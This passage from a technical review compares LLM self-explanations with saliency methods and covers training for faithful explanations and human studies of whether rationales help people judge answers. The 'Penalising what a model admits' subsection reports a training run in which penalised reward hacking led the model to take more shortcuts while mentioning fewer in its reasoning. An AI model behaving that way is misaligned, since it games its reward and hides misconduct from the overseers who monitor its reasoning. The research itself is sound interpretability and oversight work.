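The first row does not contradict the others, because it measures usefulness to a predictor and they measure the effect of removing words. A quoted sentence can help a predictor by supplying facts from the passage, even if removing that sentence would not change the model's answer. The classification studies do conflict, but the insensitive confidence figures, the number of words and the order of masking can explain much of this.

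Some of the variation probably comes from differences between models. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) compared three kinds of self-explanation using self-consistency checks, such as whether the model could still classify a text without the words it had named as important. On sentiment classification, the most faithful kind was a version of the text edited to have the opposite sentiment for Llama 2, a list of important words for Mistral, and a copy of the text with the important words blanked out for Falcon 40B. Because the most faithful kind differed for each model even on one task, a general ranking of self-explanations against saliency looks unlikely.

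The choice of saliency method also matters. Brandl and Eberle found that LRP identified influential tokens more reliably than gradient times input. They also point out that an earlier comparison by Randl and colleagues, on three classification tasks with fairly short texts, left out the more sophisticated gradient-based methods. Outperforming one weak saliency method does not show that a self-explanation is better than saliency methods in general.

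### A checklist for a fair comparison

1. Use the same model and the same prompt for both explanations. As Huang and colleagues observe, changing the prompt in effect changes the model, so compute saliency for the answer that the self-explanation accompanied. Report accuracy with and without the request for an explanation.

2. Mask the entire question or passage before comparing anything. If few answers change, the removal tests cannot rank explanations for that model and task.

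3. Ask the model which words led to its own answer, and give it that answer even when it is wrong. A request for the words that support the correct answer tests how well the model understands the text.

4. Match the number of words that are actually masked. Discard any listed words that do not occur in the input, count the rest, and cut the saliency ranking to that length for the same question. With free text, match the length and let saliency use whole sentences.

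5. Apply the same ordering rule to both, or mask all the chosen words at once. Limit both to the question and passage, so that formatting tokens don't take up places in the ranking.

6. Include a baseline that contains no information about the model. For a highlight, use random words or sentences of the same number. For a rationale, use one that another model wrote for the same answer.

7. Include the model's wrong answers and report them separately. Brandl and Eberle asked for explanations only when the model was right, but people most need an explanation when the answer may be wrong.

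8. If a predictor reads the explanations, give it the passage in both conditions and separate out explanations that contain the follow-up answer. Repeat the test with a second predictor.

9. Use enough questions. Suppose two explanations produce different outcomes on 20% of the questions, with one flipping the answer and the other not. The 95% interval for the difference between their flip rates is then about ±9 points with 100 questions, ±5 with 300 and ±2.5 with 1,200. Many of the gaps between methods in the classification studies are smaller than the interval for their sample size.

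## Using saliency to improve answers and rationales

Some researchers put the words with the highest saliency scores into a model's prompt to get more correct answers. Others train a model on attribution scores so that its self-explanations match its behaviour more closely.

### AMPLIFY

The first chain-of-thought prompts needed example rationales written by people. Krishna, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Post Hoc Explanations of Language Models Can Improve Language Models*, replaced these with sentences that a program builds from saliency scores. Their method, AMPLIFY, has four steps:

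1. Choose a small proxy model, because gradients for the large model are expensive and often unavailable. The main experiments used GPT-2, with about 125 million parameters, fine-tuned on the task.
2. Collect validation questions that the large model answered wrongly. Rank them by p(ŷ | x) − p(y | x), where p is the proxy's probability, ŷ is its wrong answer and y is the correct one. Keep the questions with the highest values.
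3. Compute gradient times input in the proxy for the correct answer, average the scores within each word, and keep the top five words.
4. Put those words into a fixed sentence between the question and its answer.

With the invented saliency map from earlier, the hamburger question would become this example:

> While eating a hamburger with friends, what are people trying to do? Choices ...

Up to ten such examples precede the new question. The large model imitates them by naming key words and then answering. Nobody computes saliency for the new question, so the words the model lists for it are a self-explanation, and saliency affects the answer only through the examples.

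The table compares AMPLIFY with answer-only prompts, whose examples have no rationales, and with chain-of-thought prompts. All figures are accuracy in percent.

| Task | GPT-3, answer only | GPT-3, chain of thought | GPT-3, AMPLIFY | GPT-3.5, answer only | GPT-3.5, chain of thought | GPT-3.5, AMPLIFY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm (Snarks) | 52.7 | 61.1 | 80.5 | 75.0 | 69.4 | 91.6 |
| Causal judgment | 55.2 | 55.2 | 60.5 | 57.8 | 63.1 | 76.3 |
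| Humorous edits of names | 64.0 | 62.9 | 78.6 | 69.6 | 62.9 | 77.5 |
| Formal fallacies | 53.6 | 50.8 | 60.1 | 51.4 | 54.6 | 59.9 |
| Translation errors | 48.2 | 50.2 | 51.7 | 43.2 | 54.7 | 60.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 69.3 | 72.6 | 73.5 | 75.7 | 75.2 | 77.9 |
| Coin flips | 54.7 | 63.3 | 65.7 | 52.9 | 61.0 | 65.3 |

Krishna and colleagues describe AMPLIFY's improvement as about 10 to 25%. On CommonsenseQA, the task closest to ordinary question answering, AMPLIFY scored 4.2 points higher than answer-only prompts with GPT-3 and 2.2 points higher with GPT-3.5. It beat chain of thought by 0.9 and 2.7 points, respectively. On the mathematics problems of GSM8K, AMPLIFY scored 27.4%, answer-only prompts 22.7% and chain of thought 43.5%.

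The largest gains come from very small test sets. Every Snarks score is a multiple of 1/36, which suggests 36 questions, so GPT-3.5's gain of nearly 17 points would be six more correct answers. The table also seems to use the best setting for each task, since GPT-3.5's Snarks score matches a run with five key words per example and its CommonsenseQA score matches a run with seven.

### Hard examples or saliency words

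AMPLIFY changes two things at once, because it adds key words and also picks questions that the large model got wrong. One of the paper's ablations, in which the researchers varied one step at a time, used random examples with key words. The results for GPT-3.5 are:

| Examples in the prompt | Average of seven tasks (%) | CommonsenseQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard examples, no key words | 60.8 | 75.7 |
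| Random examples with key words | 62.0 | 72.9 |
| Hard examples with key words | 72.7 | 77.9 |
| Hard examples, no key words | Not tested | Not tested |

With random examples, adding key words barely improved the average score, and the score on CommonsenseQA was lower. Most of the gain appeared only with hard examples. There is no result for hard examples without key words, so it is unclear whether hard examples help by themselves or only in combination with key words.

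Another ablation suggests the key words do contribute. With five examples in the prompt, increasing their number from two to five raised GPT-3.5's average accuracy from 66.0% to 69.4%. On CommonsenseQA, however, the gain was only from 76.0% to 76.7%.

There is little evidence that the saliency scores need to be faithful to improve answers. When Krishna and colleagues chose the examples whose explanations did best on a removal test, GPT-3.5 averaged 69.7%, 3 points lower than with the usual way of choosing examples. The proxy model answered only 29.1% of CommonsenseQA questions correctly, compared with 20% for guessing. Its gradients show which words a weak model associates with the correct answer, which may have little to do with how GPT-3.5 chooses its answer.

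### Saliency words, self-named words and written rationales

*Self-AMPLIFY* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2024) removed the proxy. A small open model chooses its own examples, explains the correct answers to them, and then answers new questions. The explanation can be a list of words from a saliency method, a list of words the model itself generates when asked, or a free-text post-hoc rationale. Every method in the comparison used the same examples, which separates the effect of the explanations from the effect of the choice of questions.

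The table averages the paper's results on three question-answering datasets: ARC-Challenge (science), CommonsenseQA and Social IQa (everyday social situations). The saliency method is DeepLift, which compares the network's activity on the real input with its activity on a baseline input. In Auto-CoT, the model writes its example rationales without being told the correct answer.

| Explanation in the examples | Mistral-7B (%) | Zephyr-7B (%) |
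|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5 | 57.2 |
| Step-by-step rationale (Auto-CoT) | 62.8 | 62.1 |
| Saliency words from a BERT proxy (AMPLIFY) | 64.2 | 63.9 |
| Saliency words from the model itself (DeepLift) | 65.3 | 63.6 |
| Post-hoc rationale for the correct answer | 67.9 | 64.5 |

Post-hoc rationales did best, ahead of the models' own saliency words by 2.7 points for Mistral and 0.9 for Zephyr. Each result comes from a single run, so the 0.9-point gap is weak evidence of a difference.

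The first row also includes the condition missing from AMPLIFY's ablations, though for different models. Without explanations, the two models averaged 60.4% with examples they had previously got wrong and 60.2% with examples they had got right, so hard examples alone did not help, at least for these models.

The AMPLIFY row suggests that the format of the prompt matters more than the words in it. The BERT proxy scored 20.9% on CommonsenseQA, no better than guessing, so its saliency scores are probably a poor guide to why an answer is correct. Yet adding the proxy's key words to the examples raised Zephyr's accuracy on that dataset from 53.3% to 61.3% with examples Zephyr had got right, and from 56.3% to 68.0% with examples it had got wrong. Naming some words before answering may have produced much of that gain, whichever words they were.

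Bhan and colleagues tested the choice of words directly by running Mistral ten times on five datasets with each kind of list:

| Words in the examples | All five datasets (%) | CommonsenseQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 57.5 | 58.6 |
| DeepLift | 57.7 | 59.3 |
| Named by the model | 57.6 | 60.5 |
| Random | 54.6 | 57.8 |

Saliency words beat random words by about 3 points overall, but the model's own word lists did just as well with far less computation. On CommonsenseQA, the differences could be due to chance. DeepLift averaged 58.9% and 59.7% there over ten runs for the two ways of choosing examples, compared with 66.7% and 62.3% in the single run. The test sets may have differed, but the single-run gains look unreliable.

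A smaller model, Gemma-2B, gained almost nothing from any of these prompts. The accuracy results in this section come from GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and small open models released in 2023 and 2024. The newer studies below use attribution for faithfulness and do not repeat the accuracy test on models from 2025 or 2026. Key-word prompts may help less with current models, many of which reason before answering even when the prompt includes no examples.

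### Training a model to name the word that mattered

Attribution scores come from the model's own behaviour, so they could be better training labels for faithful explanations than human-written rationales. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, tested this on tweet sentiment classification, natural language inference (SNLI) and news topic classification.

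Each label was the word that mattered most to the model's own prediction, as measured by occlusion, with a "redacted" marker replacing each hidden word. For "I hate waking up early", this might be "hate". The model was then trained to reply with that word when asked which one mattered most, using 50,000 such explanations mixed with 10,000 ordinary instructions so that it would keep its other skills.

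The models were Tulu-2 7B and 13B, versions of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. The table gives the flip rate when the named word was masked.

| Model | Task | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Tweets | 12.0 | 30.0 |
| 7B | SNLI | 19.9 | 45.7 |
| 7B | News topics | 24.8 | 19.9 |
| 13B | Tweets | 14.0 | 25.5 |
| 13B | SNLI | 17.7 | 29.9 |
| 13B | News topics | 18.5 | 28.1 |

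Many answers do not depend on any single word, so a flip rate of 30% is better than it looks. On 1,000 tweets, masking the word chosen by occlusion flipped only 34.2% of the 7B model's answers and 30.4% of the 13B model's. The trained models therefore came close to occlusion's flip rates on tweets without a separate run for each word.

Some of the improvement carried over to new tasks. Training the 13B model on tweets raised its flip rate by 7.2 points on SNLI and 4.4 on news. The benefit also extended from single words to lists. Doi and colleagues trained other versions to blank out the important word or replace it with one that reverses the prediction, but the improvements from this training did not transfer reliably to new tasks.

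A model could get these results by learning which words usually matter in a task, without learning anything about its own decisions. Doi and colleagues point out that the model trained on tweets named words such as "Iraq" and "Google" when given news articles, so it was not repeating a fixed list of emotional words. But a competent reader who knew nothing about the model would probably choose similar words. A stricter test would compare the model's word lists with those of another trained model, as Mayne and colleagues did with written explanations.

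The training also lowered the 13B model's accuracy on SNLI from 81.4% to between 65% and 70%, depending on the type of explanation it learned, although Doi and colleagues report no significant drop. Accuracy on tweets rose in most cases. If training makes predictions less stable, masking any word will flip more of them, so the trained model needs its own baseline in which random words are masked.

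### Rewarding rationales that draw on the same words as the answer

In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) extended attribution-based training to free-text rationales in question answering. Their measure works like CC-SHAP but replaces the slow Shapley calculations with LIME or a version of integrated gradients. This let them build a much larger benchmark, the Post-hoc Self-Consistency Bank, with over 85,000 answers and 428,000 rationales from two Llama models on four multiple-choice datasets.

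For each question, the model answers and then writes five different rationales. The program scores the question's words once for the answer and once for each rationale, then compares the rankings with Spearman's correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (m(m² − 1))

Here m is the number of words and dᵢ is the difference between word i's two ranks. Suppose four words rank in the order "friends", "hamburger", "eating", "trying" for the answer *have fun*. A rationale about good company might swap the middle two, so the squared differences add up to 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. A rationale about greasy food might produce the order "hamburger", "eating", "trying", "friends", which gives a sum of 12 and a ρ of −0.2.

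The rationale with the highest score becomes the preferred one, e⁺, and the one with the lowest becomes the rejected one, e⁻. Admoni and colleagues train on these pairs with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which minimises

−log σ( β [ log (π(e⁺ | x, y) / π₀(e⁺ | x, y)) − log (π(e⁻ | x, y) / π₀(e⁻ | x, y)) ] ).

In this formula, π is the model in training, π₀ is the original model, σ maps any number into the range 0 to 1, and β controls how far π may move from π₀. The loss falls as e⁺ becomes more likely relative to e⁻. The pairs come from measurements of the model, so nobody has to judge which rationale sounds better.

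The table shows the average correlation before and after training. ECQA uses the questions from CommonsenseQA, and ARC-Easy contains elementary science questions.

| Model and dataset | LIME, before | LIME, after | Integrated gradients, before | Integrated gradients, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ECQA | 0.182 | 0.206 | 0.425 | 0.437 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ECQA | 0.225 | 0.247 | 0.367 | 0.419 |
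| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC-Easy | 0.120 | 0.149 | 0.456 | 0.471 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ARC-Easy | 0.207 | 0.232 | 0.432 | 0.462 |

The gains are consistent but small, and accuracy changed by about 1 point or less. The paper mostly reports relative changes, which look much larger. For example, it reports a 92.6% improvement for the lowest-scoring of the five rationales on ARC-Easy, but the correlation only went from −0.019 to 0.018, and a percentage change from a negative number has no clear meaning.

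A user could get a higher score without training by generating five rationales and keeping the one that scores highest. With the original 8B model on ECQA, this gives an average score of 0.313 by LIME, compared with 0.206 for a typical rationale from the trained model. This method requires six attribution calculations per question, and some of the apparent gain is noise, because the highest of five noisy scores tends to be an overestimate.

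Training only on the best rationales, without the rejected ones, made the model worse. For the same model and dataset, the average fell from 0.182 to 0.107. Comparing good and bad rationales therefore seems essential to the method.

DPO's gains carried over to other datasets but not to other attribution methods. For example, training the 8B model on ARC-Easy raised its score on CODAH, a commonsense dataset, from 0.195 to 0.217. But when Admoni and colleagues trained with integrated gradients and evaluated with LIME on ECQA, the average stayed at 0.177 for one model and fell from 0.194 to 0.192 for the other.

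LIME and integrated gradients chose the same best rationale about 20% of the time, as often as two random choices among five would match. Admoni and colleagues conclude that each method captures a different kind of importance, but the disagreement may be more serious. Either the methods measure unrelated things or at least one of them is mostly noise at this level of detail. A rationale that scores well by LIME may therefore be no more faithful by another measure.

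The method also barely changed Qwen2.5-7B, raising the correlation for the lowest-scoring rationale from 0.108 to 0.109. In the original models, correct and incorrect answers had almost the same scores, so a high score does not indicate that an answer is right.

### Training a model to name the sources it used

Many users care most about whether the model relied on a particular source, such as a retrieved document or their own suggestion. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) trained models to report this. Their method, CREDIT, removes a whole source and checks whether the answer changes, much as occlusion does with a word.

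The model answers once with the source present and then four times without it. The source counts as influential if the model gave the source's answer when the source was present and at most once in the four runs without it. It counts as non-influential if the model did not adopt the source's answer, or gave that answer at least three times without the source. Training excludes the remaining cases.

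Suppose a user suggests *indigestion* for the hamburger question and the model agrees. If the model chooses *have fun* in all four runs without the suggestion, the correct report names the suggestion. If the user suggests *have fun* and the model would have chosen it anyway, the correct report is "none".

CREDIT keeps the model's reasoning and answer but replaces its final line with the correct report, then fine-tunes the model on the result. The training covers user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and answers from another AI system. Zhou and colleagues score the reports by balanced accuracy:

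BA = ½ (share of influential sources named + share of non-influential sources not named)

A model scores 0.50 if it always names the source or if it never does. Eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on user suggestions. Most rarely named a suggestion that had changed their answer. GPT-5 mini named 71% of the influential suggestions, but also 65% of the non-influential ones.

The results for three of the four models that Zhou and colleagues trained are:

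| Model | All answers, before | All answers, after | Answers that agree with the user, before | Answers that agree with the user, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Distilled DeepSeek-R1 (7B) | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.74 |

The last two columns are the better test because, across all answers, a rule that names the suggestion whenever the answer matches it would score 0.76 to 0.89 without any information about what the model would have said without the suggestion. When every answer agrees with the user, that rule can't distinguish influential suggestions from the rest, but the trained models still did.

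The controls suggest that the improvement came from the labels. Qwen3-8B scored 0.50 with shuffled labels and 0.51 when instructed to name a source only if the answer would change without that source. Training the model to acknowledge the influence in its reasoning gave 0.74 when Zhou and colleagues scored the reasoning but 0.50 when they scored the final reply, so it did not help users who see only the reply.

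The training helped with some other kinds of source more than others. For Qwen3-8B, balanced accuracy rose from 0.51 to 0.75 on answers hidden in the question's metadata and from 0.68 to 0.79 on claims of expertise, neither of which was in the training data. These gains shrank to 0.04 and 0.08 when Zhou and colleagues reworded the sources. Accuracy barely improved on notes in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model. Training on user suggestions alone lowered the score for tool outputs from 0.72 to 0.53, because the model learned to name either the user or no source at all.

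Across several types of source, the trained Qwen3-8B was still wrong in about one in six cases. When its reasoning contained a draft of the report, the final line contradicted the draft 26% of the time, up from 2% before training. For an important decision, rerunning the model without the source is still the more reliable check.

### Penalising what a model admits

The three training methods above compare an explanation with a measurement of what the model did. Judging only the explanation's text can make the explanation less honest. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a passage on this from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended.

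Google analysed a small training run, separate from its production models, that penalised shortcuts, or hacks, that the model admitted in its written reasoning. Use of hacking-related terms fell by 61%, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, admissions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change.

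If the 26% rise is in the number of shortcuts, a model that took 100 at the start would have taken 126 by the end. It would have left about 11 unmentioned at first and 46 later, while the number it admitted fell from 89 to 80. Anyone monitoring the reasoning would have seen a slight improvement even though the model was taking more shortcuts.

A model can avoid such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them, and the penalty is the same in both cases. CREDIT's labels can distinguish between the two because they count leaving out an influential source as an error. But such labels describe the model that produced them, and training changes the model, so developers should repeat the measurements on the trained model, using new questions, before relying on its explanations.

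## Whether rationales or highlights help people judge answers

In the usefulness tests described so far, a language model used the explanations to predict another model's answers. But people who use a question-answering system usually want to know whether its answer is right.

### The accept-or-reject test

In the basic experiment, a person sees a question, the system's answer and sometimes an explanation, then accepts or rejects the answer. A useful explanation leads people to accept the system's answer when it is right (*have fun*) and reject it when it is wrong (*indigestion*). Accepting a wrong answer because the system gave it is called over-reliance.

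Write s for the share of answers that are right, a for the share of right answers that people accept, and b for the share of wrong answers that they accept. Their accuracy is then

s · a + (1 − s)(1 − b).

Suppose an explanation makes people more willing to accept any answer, so that they accept 90% of right answers instead of 80%, and 50% of wrong answers instead of 40%. If half the answers are right, people still judge 70% of them correctly. If 90% are right, the share judged correctly rises from 78% to 86%, even though people notice fewer errors. A fair test therefore includes plenty of wrong answers and reports the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers separately. It also needs a group that sees no explanation, because people can judge many answers unaided.

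Ratings of helpfulness can't replace this test. Raters don't know whether the answer is right, so they may give a high score to a convincing argument for a wrong one. Confidence is no better a guide. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave visual puzzles to 27 students, who answered alone, then saw an AI's answer, then saw a heatmap or a rationale for it. They could change their own answer each time. The explanation made the students more confident but not more accurate. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the AI's answer, then fell to 48.8% with the explanation. Average confidence, on a five-point scale, fell from 3.66 to 3.61 with the AI's answer, then rose to 3.81 with the explanation.

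### Saliency maps and rationales for answers about a passage

*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024) is the study closest to this report's question. In it, 136 people recruited online judged answers to SQuAD questions about short passages. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and saw the same kind of explanation throughout. One question was what title Genghis Khan received after his death. BERT answered "Founder of the Yuan dynasty", but the correct answer, according to the passage, was *Khagan*.

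For the saliency maps, the researchers marked the 15 highest-scoring words, about as many as people highlight in a passage. For the machine rationales, they gave ChatGPT the passage, the question and BERT's answer, and told it to explain why the answer was correct. ChatGPT therefore argued for BERT's answers even when they were wrong, and its explanations contain no information about how BERT reached those answers.

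| Question set | Explanation | Correct judgements | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | Integrated gradients | 97 of 120 | 80.8 |
| Saliency | None | 95 of 120 | 79.2 |
| Saliency | LRP | 87 of 120 | 72.5 |
| Saliency | Words that people highlighted | 92 of 128 | 71.9 |
| Saliency | Only the answer highlighted | 86 of 120 | 71.7 |
| Text | Rationales that people wrote | 92 of 120 | 76.7 |
| Text | None | 87 of 120 | 72.5 |
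| Text | ChatGPT rationales | 81 of 120 | 67.5 |
| Text | Sentences copied or paraphrased from the passage | 81 of 120 | 67.5 |

None of the differences within either set was statistically significant, but with only 15 or 16 people for each kind of explanation, the study could have missed a large effect. The 95% interval for the effect of ChatGPT's rationales, compared with no explanation, runs from a loss of about 17 points to a gain of about 7. It should be wider, because each person made eight of the judgements, so the judgements aren't independent.

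The table does not show that saliency maps help more than rationales. Its two halves used different questions, and the text questions were harder even without explanations. Compared with no explanation in the same half, integrated gradients came out 1.7 points higher and ChatGPT 5 points lower, but the 6.7-point difference between them has an interval of at least ±15.

Across all the conditions, people accepted 515 of 544 right answers (95%) and 261 of 544 wrong ones (48%). Explanations could therefore improve people's judgments almost only by helping them spot wrong answers, and no kind of explanation demonstrably did that.

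People who trusted the AI more made worse judgements (a correlation of −0.38), as did people who found the explanations more helpful (−0.26). Some of this follows from the study's design, because half the answers were wrong and anyone who trusted them all would score 50%. People also filled in the trust questionnaire at the end, so they may have trusted the AI less because they had noticed errors.

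Participants rated the human highlights 1.2 points more helpful than the integrated gradients maps on a five-point scale, but the integrated gradients group made the most correct judgements. Pafla and colleagues speculate that unhelpful maps made people read more carefully, which is consistent with that group taking longer than the group shown human highlights. However, the integrated gradients group made only two more correct judgements than the group given no explanation, so the difference may be due to chance.

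### Better highlights, and how people read them

A much larger experiment did find a benefit from highlights. In *QED*, Lamm, Palomaki and colleagues (2020) designed a highlight that shows how the question connects to the passage. For "who wrote the film howl's moving castle?", it marks the sentence containing the answer and links "the film howl's moving castle" in the question to the film's title in that sentence. If a system had confused the film with the novel, the link would show the mistake.

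The researchers divided 354 people into three groups and had them judge answers to questions that Google users had asked, 50 right and 50 wrong. (The figure for wrong answers without highlights comes from the other two figures in its row.)

| Highlighting | All answers judged correctly (%) | Right answers (%) | Wrong answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.5 | 90.4 | about 45 |
| Answer and its sentence | 69.7 | 92.4 | 47.1 |
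| Answer, sentence and links to the question | 70.2 | 90.6 | 49.7 |

The links helped people catch about 5 more wrong answers in every 100, a gain that is unlikely to be due to chance. The sentence alone had a smaller and less certain effect. Detecting a difference of this size took 14,115 judgements, about 13 times as many as Pafla and colleagues collected, so the two studies don't conflict. Even with the links, people missed half the errors. They accepted roughly 71% of the system's answers, although the researchers had told them it was wrong about half the time.

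Lamm and colleagues made the highlights by hand to imitate a model that reasons in this way. A real model's highlights would contain mistakes, so the 5 points are closer to what good highlights could achieve than to what current saliency methods do achieve.

A further problem with saliency maps is that people must translate colours into importance. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) studied this step on its own in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*. They coloured the words of 150 review sentences at random and asked 50 people to rate, from 1 to 7, how important a given word had been to the model. The colours were the only information about the model, so nothing else should have affected the ratings.

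Colour had by far the largest effect on ratings. Ratings also rose with a word's length, up to about eight characters, and drifted upwards over the course of the experiment. They were lower in longer sentences and higher for emotionally strong words, as if people were partly reporting what they themselves would have relied on. One participant gave a coloured full stop a 3 out of 7, unsure why a full stop would matter.

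The researchers repeated the study with German sentences and then with real integrated gradients scores in English. Word length distorted the ratings in all three studies, while word position and capital letters had a significant effect only in the German one. These distortions matter most when a model relies on something that people wouldn't. If a model chose *have fun* from grammar alone, a faithful map would colour "trying to", and readers would tend to underrate "to" because it is short and looks unimportant. Replacing the colours with bar charts removed the effect of word length.

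### Questions that readers find hard

In one 2026 experiment, rationales raised people's accuracy by 24 points, but in others from that year they made no difference or made errors harder to notice. Much of this conflict disappears when the studies are grouped by how well readers could judge the answers unaided, whether they could check the rationale against a source, and whether the rationales supported wrong answers.

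The 24-point gain comes from a second experiment by Cohen and colleagues, in which 80 students answered ten logical reasoning questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT). All of them saw ChatGPT-5's answers, six of which were right. The students chose their own answers rather than accepting or rejecting the AI's, so the last column below counts only the cases where the AI was wrong and they chose the right answer.

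| Shown with the AI's answer | Accuracy (%) | Chose the AI's answer when it was right (%) | Corrected the AI's errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.5 | 62.5 | 27.5 |
| ChatGPT-5's explanations | 72.5 | 89.2 | 47.5 |
| Expert explanations | 55.5 | 68.3 | 36.2 |
| ChatGPT-5's stated probabilities | 47.0 | 55.0 | 35.0 |

Of the 24-point gain, 16 points came from accepting more right answers and 8 from correcting errors. Only the group with ChatGPT-5's explanations beat the 60% that a student could have scored by always copying the AI. Each condition had only 20 students, but the gap in accuracy is too large to be due to chance.

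The prompt asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two on every answer option and how it related to the argument in the question. Students could therefore compare the AI's case for its choice with its comments on the alternatives, and check both against the text. The result supports showing people an analysis of all the options, but it is weaker evidence for showing a rationale that defends only the chosen answer.

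The visual version of the experiment had 100 students, and 60% of the AI's answers were again right. Students' accuracy was 24.6% without AI and between 53.5% and 60.5% with it, but adding rationales, heatmaps or probabilities did not significantly improve on showing the AI's answer alone. Students shown rationales corrected only 16.2% of the AI's errors. Cohen and colleagues suggest that people struggle to turn sentences back into shapes, whereas an LSAT question and its explanation are both in words. The two experiments also used different models, so it is unclear which difference explains the results.

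In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) had high-school graduates judge DeepSeek-R1's answers to problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. They chose problems that participants could neither solve nor look up. Each of the five conditions had 25 participants, who each judged four right answers and four wrong ones. The last column of the table gives false trust, their term for the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

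| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | False trust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4 | 54.2 | 47.3 |
| Post-hoc rationale for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 | 43.9 |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0 | 51.0 | 43.6 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0 | 54.0 | 41.9 |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7 | 46.9 | 40.9 |

These numbers don't fully support the paper's conclusion that reasoning and post-hoc rationales persuade people whether or not the answer is right. False trust was highest when people saw no explanation. A footnote attributes this to the readers' limited knowledge, but the main text still says the explanations increase false trust. The full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, as a mildly informative explanation would.

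With about 100 judgements in each cell, a difference between two conditions has a margin of error of roughly ±14 points. The rise in accepted right answers is about as large as chance could plausibly produce, and the differences in accepted wrong answers are all well within that range. Arguments for and against an answer look promising, since only they and the summary lowered acceptance of wrong answers, but the study is too small to show that they work.

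Readers rated the post-hoc rationale helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83% of cases, more often than any other explanation, although a different model, DeepSeek-V3, had written it. The reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 had produced before answering was rated helpful least often, in 56.5% of cases. Readers accepted 86.7% of the answers when they found this reasoning helpful and 35.6% when they didn't, but they judged fewer answers correctly when they found it helpful (55.8%, compared with 66.7%).

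### Questions that readers can already judge

Before seeing each answer, participants in that study said whether they could solve the problem. Among those who said they could not, accuracy was 46.7% with the answer alone and 58.9% with the full reasoning. Among those who said they knew the answer immediately, it was 80.0% with the answer alone and 63.6% with the full reasoning. The second group was small, so its lower accuracy with the reasoning may be due to chance, but a reader who can already solve the problem has less to gain from the reasoning.

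Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, also found that written justifications did not make capable readers more accurate. They selected 40 competition mathematics problems and recruited 19 undergraduates who had passed a test of mathematics and reading. Each student judged eight answers with the model's justification and eight without. The students were right 80.9% of the time with justifications and 83.6% without them, a difference of about four judgements out of 152. Justifications raised language models' accuracy from 55.0% to 84.8% when the models had to judge at once, but models that could reason first reached 85.0% without them.

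From this the researchers developed a score for what they call error verifiability, meaning how well a justification lets a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. Let G be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let c₀ be 1 if the reader judges it correctly without the justification, and c be 1 if the reader judges it correctly with the justification. The score averages the four combinations of G and c₀ with equal weight:

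v = ¼ Σ E[c | G, c₀]

A reader who accepts every answer scores 0.5, and so does one who ignores the justification and repeats the earlier verdict. A higher score requires justifications that help readers correct mistaken verdicts without abandoning correct ones. Weighting each kind of case equally also prevents a very accurate model from getting a high score just because most of its answers are correct. But it makes the score harder to interpret, because a rare kind of case counts as much as a common one. Anyone using the score should also report plain accuracy with and without the justification.

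### A source to check the explanation against

A reader who can't solve a question may still be able to look up the answer. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, tested this with facts extracted from three news articles about animal conservation, such as where a study took place and what it found. About 30% of the answers were wrong, such as one that gave the location as Alberta in Canada instead of Scotland. Each participant received the full article, the three most relevant paragraphs or a rationale from a language model.

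People judged the answers nearly as well with the three paragraphs as with the full article, and did so faster. Rationales were also quick to use, but people who read them accepted more answers and missed more errors. This happened even though the language model, when told to justify a wrong answer, sometimes instead explained why the answer was wrong. Preliminary evidence suggests that this over-reliance was worse for complex answers, for which the full article may be the safest choice.

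This is the closest to a direct test of highlights against rationales with human readers, because both groups judged answers to the same questions. But a search program chose the paragraphs for the words they shared with the answer, without using the model that had produced it, so they were not saliency maps. They helped people check the answer against the article, which doesn't require knowing how the model reached the answer. A faithful saliency map might help people less if the model had relied on the wrong part of the article.

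In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess an AI system's verdicts on claims from fact-checking websites. Everyone saw the verdict and a certainty score, and could open two evidence documents. One group also saw a rationale for the verdict, and another saw an explanation of why the system was uncertain, such as a conflict between the two documents. For each of eight claims, participants chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

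Participants said the evidence was the most useful information in every condition, whether the AI was right or wrong. They used it less when they also had a rationale, but returned to it when the rationale seemed inadequate or flawed. People who trusted the system more tended to use the explanations, while those who trusted it less tended to use the evidence. People can therefore rely on a rationale instead of checking the evidence, particularly when they trust the system most.

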